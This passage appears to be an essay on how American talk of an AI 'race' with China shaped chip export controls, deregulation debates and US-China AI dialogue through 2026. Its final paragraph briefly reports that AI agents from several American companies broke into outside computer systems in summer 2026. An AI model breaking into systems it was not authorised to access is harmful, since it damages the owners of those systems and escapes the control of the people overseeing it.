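Ideas from the friendly AI debate most clearly influenced the export controls of October 2022, which cut China off from the most advanced chips. Transformer cites *Wired* reporting that traces the controls to a few officials who had worked together in Washington. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, people in the Biden administration began to discuss whether AGI was close, whether it would arrive suddenly, and whether its first owner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's phrase.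 Axios reporters later wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China.

Even so, the government had other reasons to restrict chips. China could use them for weapons and surveillance, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes earlier US controls on particular Chinese companies. Some tightening would probably have come without any talk of superintelligence. The belief that the first AGI would be decisive may explain why officials went so far, but the first broad controls came a month before ChatGPT was released, when few politicians were thinking about AGI.

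China's response shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of talk. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) warns that China is also listening when American companies tell Washington that the winner of the race will dominate the world. If Chinese leaders believe this, they will want to catch up or to stop everyone, perhaps by attacking Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Werner notes that China had already restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. But a government that had just lost access to foreign chips would have taken these steps even without American talk of a race.

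In other cases the race looks more like a justification than a cause. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved the decision right. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform six months earlier, so R1 can't have prompted it.

The belief in a race has also supported opposite policies. The Biden administration thought that winning meant keeping advanced chips from China. Sacks thought it meant getting the world to run on American technology, and he preferred Chinese companies to depend on American chips rather than learn to make their own. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chips to China in the same summer that it published "Winning the Race".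 The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Nvidia's desire to sell and several Trump advisers' doubts that AGI was close explain the policy better than the word "race", which both administrations used.

Lobbyists who cited competition with China to oppose AI regulation have had mixed success. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a proposal to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters said the country would otherwise lose the arms race. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opponents of SB 1047, the California safety bill, warned that it would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous their uses were.

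Abiri thinks the argument for deregulation fails even if there is a race. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up its safety rules gets a lead that may last only months. Someone who believes AI will soon improve itself could reply that a few months might be enough.

### What China is trying to do

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks China is not racing to superintelligence. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he calls the race for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If China is racing to superintelligence, though, much of the American rhetoric fairly describes a danger.

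Transformer's evidence comes mainly from Chinese policy documents. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main plan for AI, focuses on spreading AI through industry, helping the economy and coping with an ageing population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the Chinese term for AGI means something closer to "general-purpose AI". The government has also made no coordinated attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would probably require.

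Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. But Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body to learn about the physical world.

People who favour competing reply that governments don't publish their most important military plans, so the absence of superintelligence from a five-year plan proves little. They also argue that China's caution may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have so little of it. If that is why they hold back, they might race once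 they had enough chips, and the export controls would be one reason they aren't racing now.

Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund made a similar case in a debate at Johns Hopkins University, reported by IT Brief New Zealand. Gorman quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was never money but bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek built strong models with chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with export controls, but it had to make its software more efficient to do so. This is good evidence that the controls slow Chinese companies down, but not that the Chinese government wants superintelligence.

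The case for competing rests only partly on superintelligence. An AI well short of that could help a government spy on its citizens or win a war. Nobody seriously disputes that China wants to be good at AI, and Dario Amodei has warned that it could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. He favours an "entente" of democracies that would restrict their rivals' access to chips, then offer them a share of AI's benefits in return for political reform. Even Werner, who criticises race talk, thinks the technology is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage, and says alarm would be reasonable if China were fully committed and the United States were lagging.

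Public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but that its government has not made superintelligence a national project. That could change quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and argues that China may feel forced to race if the American story of a race takes hold. If that happened, nobody could tell afterwards that the story had been mistaken, because both countries would be racing and each could cite the other as its reason.

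### Agreements between rivals

The only direct testimony about how American race talk affects people in China is one remark, which Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, later passed on to a journalist. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. The remark describes the kind of harm that critics predict.

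Xiao, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, develops the same worry more fully in *Beyond the AI Race*, arguing that when people think of AI as a race, they see a rival's precautions as strategic moves, and politicians can't cooperate without appearing to concede something. There was some sign of this in Washington in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

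Yet Bessent soon spoke for the United States about an understanding with China. The two countries held a summit in September 2026, the same month the press quoted Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Afterwards, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026).

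Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't describe any, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

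These contacts show that governments can cooperate even while they talk about winning a race. The American president was using the language of total victory when his government agreed to the dialogue. Similarly, in 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, while the United States was tightening export controls.

They are weaker evidence against the claim that race talk makes cooperation harder or limits what it can achieve. The incident channel is almost exactly the small first step Xiao had recommended. Xiao argued that a malfunctioning AI could look like a deliberate attack, and a government might retaliate before it learned the truth. Two countries racing as fast as they can would both want such a channel, since neither would have to slow down, just as the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a hotline while they were building more missiles.

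Limits on how powerful AI may become would be a much harder test. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, an unwritten promise gives neither much reason to expect the other to hold back. The announcements from September and November mention no inspections or limits on training.

It is also unclear why the two governments started talking. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several American companies had broken into outside computer systems, which may have worried leaders more than any argument about language. Fear of the race could even have encouraged the talks, since leaders who think AI will decide the balance of power have more reason to discuss it than leaders who think it is just another industry. Nobody knows whether the talks would have begun years earlier, or gone further, if American officials and companies had described China's AI programme differently over the previous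 nine years.
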